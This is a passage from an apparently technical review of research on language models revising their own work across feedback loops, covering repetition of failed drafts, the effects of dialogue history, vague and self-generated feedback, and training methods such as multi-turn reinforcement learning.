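They took 83 repeated drafts from Llama 3.1 8B and 120 from GLM-4 9B, all on exact-length tasks, and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Everything else was the same, including the number of revisions left. The table shows how much removing the dialogue changed each result, in percentage points.

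| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Later drafts repeat an earlier one | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Final success | +10.8 | +5.0 |

With the dialogue removed, both models escaped the repetition far more often and made better next edits, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Escaping an old draft evidently isn't enough if the model still can't make an edit of the right size. Removing the dialogue also changes the length of the prompt and the number of copies of the draft, among other things, so it's unclear from this experiment which change matters.

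GLM also repeated itself less when it was shown less of the dialogue. In a smaller test with 60 repeated drafts from GLM on the other two families, the next draft was new in 10.0% of cases with the full dialogue, 25.0% with the last two rounds, 51.7% with the last round and 66.7% with no dialogue. Final success never exceeded 5.0%.

In other models and tasks, removing the dialogue sometimes made escape less likely. The next table shows the change in the escape rate, in points, for 868 repeated drafts, with the number of drafts in brackets. The last column excludes trajectories in which the model repeated itself at the first revision.

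| Model | Task | All repeats | Without first-revision repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Word position | +17.8 (180) | +25.9 (162) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Last word of sentence | −18.6 (59) | −4.2 (48) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence length | +33.3 (45) | +33.3 (45) |
| Qwen3 14B | Word position | +2.2 (179) | +12.7 (150) |
| Qwen3 14B | Last word of sentence | −25.0 (32) | +5.6 (18) |
| Qwen3 14B | Sentence length | −31.7 (180) | +13.0 (92) |
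| Falcon-H1 7B | Word position | +36.0 (111) | +37.6 (109) |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Last word of sentence | −60.6 (71) | −16.7 (24) |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Sentence length | +18.2 (11) | +18.2 (11) |

Much of the negative effect comes from the test's design. If the first revision is identical to the first draft, the feedback is identical too. Removing the dialogue then recreates the prompt that led to the repeat, as deleting failed tool calls did in Gumaan's tests. The model wrote the same text again in 199 of 209 such cases.

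Without these cases, both of Qwen's negative results become positive, and the two results that remain negative come from only 48 and 24 drafts. Final success again changed little, by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine rows. The ninth row, Falcon on sentence length, has only 11 drafts.

### Comments from a model that knows the answer

Few tasks have a checker that can list every error. *Feedback Friction*, by a different group also led by a Jiang, approximated such a checker as closely as it could for mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Its comments came from a model that could see the correct answer. The group masked the final answer if it appeared in a comment, so the solving model still had to work it out.

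Even so, after ten rounds the models had levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by fully using the feedback. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 had still not solved. It attributed 64.6% of them on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to a failure to use the feedback, as well as 72.4% on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, and 100% on both GPQA and AIME 2024. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude's shares ranged from 62.8% to 100%. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

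For Claude without extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed 28.0% of the remaining failures on MMLU-Pro and 25.0% of those on TriviaQA to feedback that was wrong, unclear or irrelevant.

Jiang and colleagues looked for causes and ruled out several. Models did not resist correction more on well-known subjects or on problems that take more steps, and different models got stuck on mostly different questions. When asked whether they understood the feedback and would update their view, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, but then often failed to apply the correction.

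Confidence was the one factor with a clear link. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer and calculated the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two. They compared this with the improvement rate:

improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

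A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100% and gives a rate of 0.5. The rate was close to zero where entropy was lowest and between 0.4 and 0.8 where entropy was high.

This explains less than it seems to, because the prompt for the 50 answers already contained the previous attempt and the feedback on it. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading that feedback has, in effect, already shown that it resists correction. Measuring entropy before any feedback would better test whether confidence comes before the resistance.

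They also tried to make two Llama 4 models vary their answers more. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more diverse but barely improved accuracy, because few of the new answers were right. They got better results when they also drew 25 answers each round, discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy then rose on all four benchmarks tested but still fell short of the target.

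On multiple-choice questions, a model can achieve some of that gain without understanding the comments. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeats a wrong one must reach the right one by its fourth attempt. If a question stayed unsolved for ten rounds, the 25 answers in several of those rounds probably contained no new option, and the method reused an old one. The gains on AIME and TriviaQA are more informative because the models could not find the right answer by elimination.

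Models take up simpler corrections more readily. *Feedback Friction* focuses on problems that a model has already failed, whereas *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured whether models could fix one specific issue in a response. When flaws were deliberately introduced, a large model fixed the issue in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without, and a small model in 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. Both models could often fix such flaws without feedback, so the fixes were probably already within their abilities.

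### Correcting the response directly

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop in which the user edits the failed response directly instead of commenting on it in a new message. The user corrects the wrong sentence and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues writing from there. This removes the mistake from the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

A large-scale test of this used GPT-5-mini as the user. GPT-5-mini had access to the correct answer, wrote comments that did not reveal it, and then made the edits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after nine rounds of feedback. The "edited copy" condition used the same kind of edit but sent the corrected response as a new message and kept the full dialogue.

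| Task and model | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited copy | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

In-place feedback did best throughout, but the source of its gain over ordinary feedback varied. On GPQA, most of the gain came from the edit, since the edited copy did nearly as well as in-place feedback. Some of that gain may be due to GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that wrote part of the solution. For Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-hard, the edited copy did no better than ordinary feedback, so the whole gain came from continuing without the old dialogue.

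Choi and colleagues then used logic puzzles to separate what a model keeps from what it corrects. In these puzzles the model fills a grid from a set of clues, and a program names up to four wrong cells with their correct values. Suppose a response has eight correct cells and four wrong ones, and the feedback names two of the wrong ones. The next response keeps seven of the eight correct cells, fixes one of the two named errors and fixes one of the two unnamed ones. It then has these scores:

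- Correctness-preserving ratio: 7/8, the share of correct cells that stay correct.
- Feedback acceptance ratio: 1/2, the share of named errors that the model fixes.
- Correction-through-reasoning ratio: 1/2, the share of unnamed errors that it also fixes.

With ordinary feedback, the models preserved more than 90% of correct cells throughout. But they accepted less of the feedback as the dialogue grew, even though it gave them the right values, and their fix rate for errors the feedback didn't name eventually fell below 10%. The errors left in late rounds may simply be harder, but in-place feedback did better on unnamed errors in every round and on named ones in the later rounds.

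Choi and colleagues also regenerated responses with only the puzzle, the latest response and the latest feedback in the prompt. Compared with this shorter prompt, the full dialogue helped the models preserve correct cells but made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing unnamed errors. The researchers suspect that copying explains both effects. If so, removing the dialogue may also make a model lose parts that were already right, which the word-count experiment could not show.

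The method depends on good edits, and GPT-5-mini's were appropriate in only 40.6% of the MATH-hard cases that Choi and colleagues checked with Gemma. People may make better edits. In one study, 15 researchers who revised summaries of scientific papers rated in-place editing above ordinary feedback on every measure, including fatigue, but preferred a mixture of the two. The method also needs software that lets a model continue a half-finished response. Most commercial providers don't offer this, so Choi and colleagues tested only open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

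## What happens when the feedback is vague or comes from the model itself?

Vague feedback changes a model's work without reliably improving it. "Improve it" gives a model no information about the attempt, because the message is the same whether the attempt is right or wrong. The model's own criticism can be more specific, but it is only useful if the model can tell good work from bad. Both kinds of feedback matter because many tasks have no tests to run.

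### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn loops with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 data-science programs and 50 hard olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers used three vague requests, in which they told the model that its work was good and asked it to "improve it", "make it better" or "refine it". They also used two specific requests per domain, in which they asked for a particular improvement, such as more novel ideas or faster code.

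From the second turn on, the prompt contained only the model's last output and the request, so it no longer included the original task. This affects how to interpret the results for code and mathematics.

For ideas, the amount of change depended mostly on the model. The table shows the lexical novelty of the twelfth version, which is the percentage of its phrases that were new.

| Model | "Improve it" | "Refine it" | "More novel and surprising" |
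|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.2 | 49.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.7 | 37.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.4 |

Llama had almost stopped producing new phrases, while Claude was still rewriting most of its text. All four models changed their text less when told to "refine it" than when told to "improve it", so even a choice between near-synonyms can affect how much a model revises.

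Larger changes did not necessarily produce better ideas. Asked for more novelty, Claude turned a plan for swarms of ocean sensors into engineered plankton, then into quantum-entangled organisms. By the tenth turn, it described the ocean as deleted browser history. A Gemini model rated each version. The originality score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 by the third turn, while the feasibility score fell from 5 to 1. The request for practicality had the opposite effect, and Claude's ideas scored close to full marks for feasibility and clarity by the eighth turn.

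### Programs that grew and stopped working

Code got worse quickly. Claude's first programs passed the tests in up to 90% of cases, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. The programs also grew. After 12 turns of "make it better", Claude's code had about 44 times as many lines as at the start, compared with 14 times when it was asked for speed and 10 times when it was asked for readability.

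In Javaji and colleagues' phrase counts, about 60% of the phrases in Claude's twelfth program were still new under "improve it". That doesn't fit their description of fixation on one solution, with a near-total collapse in novelty.

Much of the collapse probably happened because the prompt left out the task. A benchmark's tests check whether a program solves a particular problem, and a model given only a short snippet can't determine which parts it has to preserve. The experiment is therefore a harsh test of vague feedback, and a loop that kept the task in the prompt might do much better.

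### Late gains in mathematics

In mathematics, accuracy rose late in the loop, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama, averaged over the requests. Llama's accuracy on the last turn depended heavily on the request. It was 82% when the model was told to elaborate on each step, 44% with "make it better" and 34% with "improve it". With "refine it", accuracy was 16% or less.

Llama reached no more than 22% when asked for an alternative method, the only request that called for exploration. If a wrong method were the main obstacle, this request should have helped more than asking for elaboration. Perhaps the models could not find another method that worked, especially without the problem in their context.

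The 82% calls for caution because it would be remarkable for such a small model to solve most of a set of olympiad problems that it could no longer see. A Gemini model graded the attempts with the correct answer and all 12 attempts in its prompt, and it may have been more likely to accept long, detailed solutions. Automatically comparing the final answers with the correct ones would show how much of the gain is real.

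One of Claude's trajectories shows what vague feedback lacks. The problem came down to linking any two numbers from 1 to n that add up to a perfect square, and finding how large n must be for all the numbers to form one connected network. The answer is 14. When n is 13, the numbers 2, 7 and 9 are cut off from the rest. Adding 14 connects them because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25.

Claude first answered 15. It found the right answer on the third turn and kept it for four turns, while the loop kept prompting it to improve. On the seventh turn it went back to 15 and stayed there until the end. It had explored enough to find the solution, but the feedback included no signal to stop.

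### When the code is its own specification

Peitek and colleagues obtained much more stable results when they asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable. They ran three versions of each file through five rounds of revision: the original, one with meaningless names and one without comments. They used three different requests, set the temperature to zero and included only the latest code in the prompt. The model could tell from the code what the program had to do, so it lost little by not seeing an earlier prompt.

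The general request was to "refactor this code for improved readability". The table shows the percentage of lines that stayed the same in each round.

| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 76 | 86 | 89 | 92 |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31 | 65 | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| No comments | 44 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 89 |

Most of the restructuring happened in the first two rounds. The average file grew from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73, and from about three methods to six. Since the original files already followed good practice, Peitek and colleagues suspect that some of these changes were unnecessary. They did not measure whether people found the revised code easier to read.

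They also conclude that the three versions converged on a shared form. The line and method counts support this, but the similarity scores are less clear. Similarity between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the other two pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. GPT-5.1's revisions settled from each starting point, but the resulting texts were hardly more alike than the versions it started with.

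The code mostly kept working. Peitek and colleagues ran 59,489 tests across all versions of the 154 files with usable tests, and 98.2% passed. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Many of the failures involved edge cases that a programmer could easily miss, such as empty input. Later rounds occasionally fixed these failures.

A more specific request did not always help the code stop changing. When the request emphasised the names of variables and methods, GPT-5.1 kept renaming them. Renaming affected an average of 20.5% of the lines per round in the original files, compared with 4.9% under the general request, and was still near 20.5% in the last rounds. A request that emphasised comments led to large changes in the first round and few afterwards.

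Names may be harder to settle because many are equally good, and each new request implies that the current ones need work. The prompt also didn't show that GPT-5.1 had just chosen those names itself. Peitek and colleagues suggest testing whether keeping earlier versions in the prompt would reduce the back-and-forth, though the evidence on copying suggests that this could make the model more likely to return to them.

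### Settling and knowing when to stop

Prose can settle even faster. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 conference abstracts ten times under a general request for clarity, concision and good scientific style. At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 5.9% of the text, measured by edit distance, and the last changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the average size of the edits closely followed

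Δₜ = 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where Δₜ is the edit distance between version t and the next one. The first term shrinks by about 60% with every revision. The second is the size of the small edits that remain.

A Gemini model compared the original, the first revision and the final revision of ten of the abstracts, and preferred the final revision every time. The average clarity score it gave rose from 4.0 for the originals to 4.7 after one revision and 5.0 at the end. Vague feedback therefore seems to work well for polishing prose, where the revising model's own preferences are a reasonable guide. But the sample is small, and Gemini may share those preferences.

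Some models never decide that they are finished. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. They could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt or reject it, and declare that they were done. In one of the three setups, they had to create a "better" version of themselves and decide what "better" meant.

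Across all setups, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts and stopped in all nine runs, usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o rejected 3.6% and stopped in one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 versions, and it still didn't stop.

About 30% of the distinct words in each of GPT-4o's prompts were new, but new words don't necessarily mean exploration. When it wrote version 50, which it justified as a "remarkable evolution", it kept the same eight sections and swapped labels and adjectives, for example replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

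Claude's early stopping may reflect better judgement, or just a stronger tendency to leave prompts unchanged. The same model wrote and judged each prompt, so the stopping rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Revising an answer or simply answering again

A revision is only worth making if it beats a fresh attempt. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one condition, the model answered a question again from scratch. In the other, it saw its first answer, which the prompt attributed to another annotator, and could agree or disagree.

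On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, four of the five models did about equally well whether they answered again or revised. GPT-4o, for example, scored 79.4% when it answered again and 79.2% when it revised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised, scoring 80.9% instead of 82.9%. When the models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, revising increased the squared error of all five, by 8% to 29%. The increase was smaller when the prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, so some of it came from the invitation to disagree.

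The one exception was Claude's score on questions about the order of events, which rose from 53.0% to 54.8% with revision. The results table marks this gain as statistically significant, although the text says that no model improved significantly.

More rounds of revision did not help. In tests of up to five rounds on the mathematics questions, nearly all of the change came in the first round. The newer GPT-5.2 also scored lower after revising its answers, falling from 84.2% to 83.1%.

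Tao and colleagues use information theory to explain these results. A model that sees only the question and its own answer has received no new information about the correct answer. This is true, but it doesn't prove that revision must fail, since a person who checks a sum receives no new information either and may still find a mistake. The human participants in the study improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the same mathematics questions without outside help.

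The models could detect some of their own mistakes. On the mathematics questions, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But these changes helped little, partly because the new answer was often wrong too.

Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each first answer was correct. All five did better than with unaided revision. GPT-4o scored 86.5% instead of 79.1%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 81.6% instead of 75.7%. Llama improved even though it corrected only 16.8% of its wrong answers, while ruling out the first answer and guessing at random among the other three would have corrected 33.3%. Much of the weaker models' gain came from leaving correct answers alone, and they kept at least 97% of those.

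### Letting the model choose to start afresh

*SELF-REDRAFT* gives the model an explicit way to explore when it revises code without running it. It extends Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work. In the version of Self-Refine used for comparison, each critique of a program ends in "pass", which stops the loop, or "refine", which asks for small improvements. Self-Redraft adds a third option, "redraft", for programs that need a different method.

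The test used 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and six models, with up to 16 rounds per problem. Both loops began with the same first programs. On average, Self-Redraft's solve rate was 0.615 percentage points higher than Self-Refine's, a difference of six to seven problems.

The gain is small partly because new drafts also break programs that were already correct. For two of the models, the table shows the percentage of initially wrong programs that each loop repaired and the percentage of initially correct programs that it broke.

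| Model | Repaired, Self-Refine | Repaired, Self-Redraft | Broken, Self-Refine | Broken, Self-Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 19.52 | 23.02 | 1.70 | 2.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.15 | 6.74 | 1.68 | 3.78 |

Suppose a share p of the first programs is correct, and the loop repairs a share r of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the correct ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) · r − p · b

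For Llama 4 Maverick, the option to redraft adds 2.59 points to r and 2.10 to b. The extra repairs outweigh the extra damage only if p is below 2.59 / (2.59 + 2.10), or about 55%. For GPT-4.1 nano, the limit is about 85%. If these rates stayed the same on easier problems, where more of the first programs are correct, the option could do more harm than good.

Starting over therefore depends on how well the model can judge whether its program is correct. A small edit to a correct program may leave it working, but a new draft discards the working code. The model also has to tell whether a wrong program needs a small repair or a new method.

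An example in the paper shows both the promise and the weakness of self-criticism. The task gives two lists of equal length and allows swaps between matching positions. The goal is to use as few swaps as possible so that the last number in each list is also its largest. The first program reported that this was impossible if any position lacked the list's largest number, so it failed even the first example in the task. Running that example would have exposed the error at once. The new draft's plan, to try the task with and without swapping the last pair, was sound. But the critique written between the two drafts discusses a helper function that does not appear in the first program as printed. Either the model invented it or the paper shows the wrong program.

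Choosing "redraft" also doesn't guarantee a new method. In a blinded check, other models saw a program before and after a revision and guessed whether the critique had asked for a refinement or a new draft. GPT-5 mini recognised only 22% of Llama 4 Maverick's redrafts and 51% of GPT-4.1 nano's. The paper attributes this to critiques that give too little guidance on a better method. The models may also be copying earlier work, because the prompt for a new draft still contains every earlier program and critique. Removing these from the redraft prompt and sampling at a temperature above zero would test this.

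### Why pass@8 is out of reach

Self-Redraft also stayed well below pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight independent samples is correct. To estimate it, the researchers drew 16 programs per problem and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that a random eight of the 16 include a correct program is

pass@8 = 1 − C(16 − c, 8) / C(16, 8)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If only one of the 16 programs is correct, it has an even chance of being among the eight, so pass@8 is 50%.

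A user who has to submit one program can't count on that 50%. Picking one of the eight at random would give a correct program only 6.25% of the time. Reaching 50% would take a judge that always picks a correct program when there is one, so pass@8 is an upper bound for any method that draws eight samples and submits one. How close a method gets to that bound depends on how well it chooses.

Self-Redraft can exceed this bound because it can write up to 17 programs and may find a solution that is not among the eight samples. Most of its loops ended early, however, because the model had classified its program as correct.

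## How does training change a model's tendency to repeat?

Training can make a model more or less likely to repeat itself. In mathematics, rewarding single answers has made models more likely to repeat a failed answer. In programming, training on whole trajectories has made successive attempts differ more.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Single-turn training allows one attempt per problem, while multi-turn training allows several, with feedback between them.

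### Training on single answers

Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on single answers to mathematics problems, then gave it five attempts at each problem. On about 70% of the problems it got wrong all five times, it gave the same answer every time.

That figure has no counterpart from before training, so it can't show that training caused the repetition. To test this, they compared published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of answers that were effective, meaning new within the trajectory.

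| Training algorithm | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |

The share fell in every case, but the table is not a fair basis for ranking the algorithms because each was used on a different model. Before training, these were also base models that had not learned to follow instructions, so some of their variety may have been noise. The 15.4% figure is also puzzling, because five attempts can't give a share below 20%. Either these trajectories were longer or some answers, such as malformed ones, did not count.

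In one example, a model tried new ideas before reinforcement learning but repeated a mistake after single-turn training. The letters of the alphabet take their values from a repeating pattern with one unknown number, X, and the model has to find X from the total value of the word "numeric". Before training, the model tried several readings of the pattern and worked out that it repeats every eight letters, but it ran out of attempts before finding the answer. After training, the model wrongly matched the seven letters of "numeric" to the first seven numbers in the pattern and solved X − 3 = −1. It then repeated the same derivation four more times and never found the answer.

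### Why a narrower choice of answers leads to repetition

Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to training that concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. This raises the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples match.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The collision probability is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The entropy H is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or 0.325, so the lower bound on the collision probability, exp(−H), is 0.72. If the two answers were equally likely, the collision probability and the bound would both be 0.5.

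The collision probability is the average of q(y), the probability of answer y, when y is drawn from the model. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, which here is −H. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the bound.

Five independent samples form ten pairs, so when two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 8.2 pairs match. All five samples agree 59% of the time. For all five to agree 70% of the time, the favoured answer would need a probability of about 0.93.

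However, lower entropy only raises the minimum amount of repetition, and the probability of the most likely answer can matter more than the entropy. A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 0.69 and repeats itself 50% of the time. A model that gives one answer 75% of the time and 25 others 1% each has a higher entropy, 1.37, yet repeats itself 57% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the model draws every attempt from the same distribution and ignores the feedback. In a real loop, the failed answer is in the prompt, and the model may copy it. Independent samples from the same trained model would help separate repetition caused by training from repetition caused by copying.

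### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new data. During training, the model gets several attempts at an ordinary mathematics problem, and the only feedback after a wrong answer is a message such as "Try again". The prompt keeps all the earlier attempts. The reward for a trajectory that ends with a correct answer at attempt t is

R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

where E/T is the share of effective answers. The first term shrinks with every attempt, which encourages the model to succeed early. In their experiments γ was 0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. If no answer is correct, this term is zero. The second term is a penalty for repetition, and λ sets its size.

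If λ is 0.3, a model that succeeds on its third attempt after two different wrong answers receives a reward of 0.125. If the two wrong answers were the same, E/T is 2/3 and the reward drops to 0.025. Five identical wrong answers incur a penalty of 0.24, while five different ones incur none. The penalty discourages repetition, but it is the same for a random guess as for a well-reasoned alternative.

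The next table shows how often each model succeeded within five attempts, in percent. "Single" and "multi" stand for single-turn and multi-turn training on the mathematics set. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the models did not train on it.

| Model | Maths, untrained | Maths, single | Maths, multi | MMLU, untrained | MMLU, single | MMLU, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
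| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

Reinforcement learning of either kind produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and multi-turn training added between 5.5 and 8.8 points for these models. The MMLU results are more informative about repetition because each question has four options, as on GPQA, so a model that fails all five attempts must have repeated an answer or given an invalid one. Single-turn training made such failures more common in the two smallest Qwen models, while multi-turn training made them less common in all four.

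Multi-turn training did not help on every task. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Llama 3.2 3B scored 39.8% after multi-turn training and 44.5% after single-turn training.

Several variations show which parts of the method matter:

- Including the "try again" message raised peak success by more than 8% over a blank prompt, while its exact wording made little difference.
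- Training with up to ten attempts was no better than training with up to five when the test allowed five, though it helped when the test allowed more.
- A constant reward, a linear decay and the exponential decay gave similar success rates, but the exponential decay needed about 10% fewer attempts.

The share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. This does not prove the model explored more after a failure, because the share also rises as the model solves more problems on its first attempt. Measuring the share only on problems the model fails, with and without the repetition penalty, would isolate the penalty's effect.

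### What the theorem about loops proves

Liu and colleagues also prove that a model that sees its earlier attempts can do at least as well as one that samples independently. The model can ignore those attempts, which makes it equivalent to sampling independently, so its best strategy can't be worse than the best independent one.

The theorem compares the best possible policies (rules for choosing each attempt), but an actual model may use the history badly. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. Two independent samples include the right answer 19% of the time. A two-attempt loop that rules out the failed answer always succeeds, because only the right answer remains. But if seeing the failed answer raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the loop succeeds only 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, of the time.

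The theorem allows all three policies. To conclude that loops do better, Liu and colleagues also assume that each later attempt is at least as likely to succeed as an independent one. That assumption needs testing, and in earlier experiments small models often did worse in a loop than with independent samples.

### Learning from successful trajectories

A simpler training method is to collect successful trajectories and have the model imitate them. Zheng and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model 200 times on each of 13,213 training problems from CodeContests, allowing up to three attempts per run and giving it their planning prompts after each failure.

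They kept the 60% of trajectories whose final program passed all the tests. These trajectories covered 7,238 problems, including 1,105 that the model had solved only by making more than one attempt. They then deleted the planning prompts but kept the model's responses, so that the model would learn to plan without being asked. After removing near-duplicates, they trained on 160,600 trajectories with more than one attempt. The training target was only the last response in each trajectory, so the model practised writing a correct program after a failure without practising the failures.

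After training, similarity scores between successive programs fell. In the loop, the success rate rose from 24.1% to 29.7% with one submission from three programs. With 100 submissions from 300 programs, it rose from 56.2% to 61.1%, slightly above the 59.6% that the untrained model reached with the planning prompts.

The single-submission gain depends on the temperature. Both figures come from runs at 1.0, but the untrained model scored 29.5% in the same kind of loop at 0.2. Part of the gain may therefore come from training making good programs more likely, as a lower temperature does. That effect can't explain the gain with 100 submissions as easily, because variety matters more there.

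The choice of training data made a large difference, as the next table shows.

| Training data | 1 of 3 | 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.1 | 56.2 |
| Solutions supplied with CodeContests | 16.6 | 44.9 |
| The model's own first-attempt solutions, code only | 26.8 | 58.3 |
| Its own multi-attempt trajectories, code only | 29.1 | 60.0 |
| Its own multi-attempt trajectories, with planning text | 29.7 | 61.1 |

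Training on the supplied solutions made the model worse. Zheng and colleagues think these solutions were too unlike the model's own output, and some relied on outdated Python features. Training on multi-attempt trajectories worked better than training on first-attempt solutions, perhaps because first-attempt solutions mostly cover problems the model can already solve. Keeping the planning text added only about a point.

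Zheng and colleagues credit much of the improvement to greater exploration, but other factors may have contributed. Text other than code rose from 37% to 50% of the model's responses, so the model may have reasoned more before writing each program. The training data also came from prompts that asked for a fresh start after a failure, so the model may have learned to change methods by imitating its training examples. Counting how many of the new successes used a different method from the failed program would test their explanation.

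Training helped most on hard problems. On TACO, the success rate with 100 submissions fell slightly on easy problems, from 60.2% to 58.9%, and rose on the hardest ones, from 9.0% to 12.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's results were close to the original model's.

### Reinforcement learning with test results

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to the whole programming loop. The model had three attempts and saw the results of the public tests after each failure. It received a reward of 1 if its final program passed all the public and private tests and −1 if it failed any. There was a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code, and another for drifting too far from the original model. The reward did not directly penalize repetition, but a model that returned the same failed program three times would always receive −1.

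The table compares this with single-turn training on the CodeContests test set. Both columns show success with one submission from three programs, in percent.

| Model | Training | Independent samples | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single-turn | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-turn | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single-turn | 27.3 | 32.9 |
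| Llama 3.1 70B | Multi-turn | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Multi-turn training helped the 8B model only in the feedback loop, and its independent samples got slightly worse. Single-turn training also raised the 70B model's success in the loop by 5.4 points, so it doesn't necessarily lower overall performance there. This is consistent with the findings from mathematics, because a model can repeat itself more and still solve more problems, and the feedback here was richer than "try again".

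Gehring and colleagues compared each program with the model's previous attempt using chrF, a score based on the short runs of characters that two texts share. Before training, both models made only minimal edits and frequently returned the same program despite feedback on its errors. After training, they made larger edits and repaired every type of error more often.

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the larger edits were just wider guessing by replacing the real test results with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when a program passed the public tests. With this random feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, and the loss in pass@1 grew as they got more attempts. The models must have been using the content of the real feedback.

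Pass@10 fell much less. With ten trajectories, varied guesses often include a correct program even if the feedback is useless. The training therefore seems to have improved both targeted repair and variety within a trajectory.

Variety across trajectories may also have fallen. For the 70B model, multi-turn training raised the success rate by a relative 46% with one submission chosen from three programs, but by only 8%, from 50.3% to 54.5%, with ten chosen from 100. Gehring and colleagues see this as further evidence that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. Another explanation is that the original model already solved most of the problems within its reach when it generated 100 programs, so training had less to add.

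Training also changed which method worked better with a fixed budget. The original 8B model generally did best with independent samples. After training, loops of three, five or ten attempts beat independent sampling for both models, and loops of five did best.

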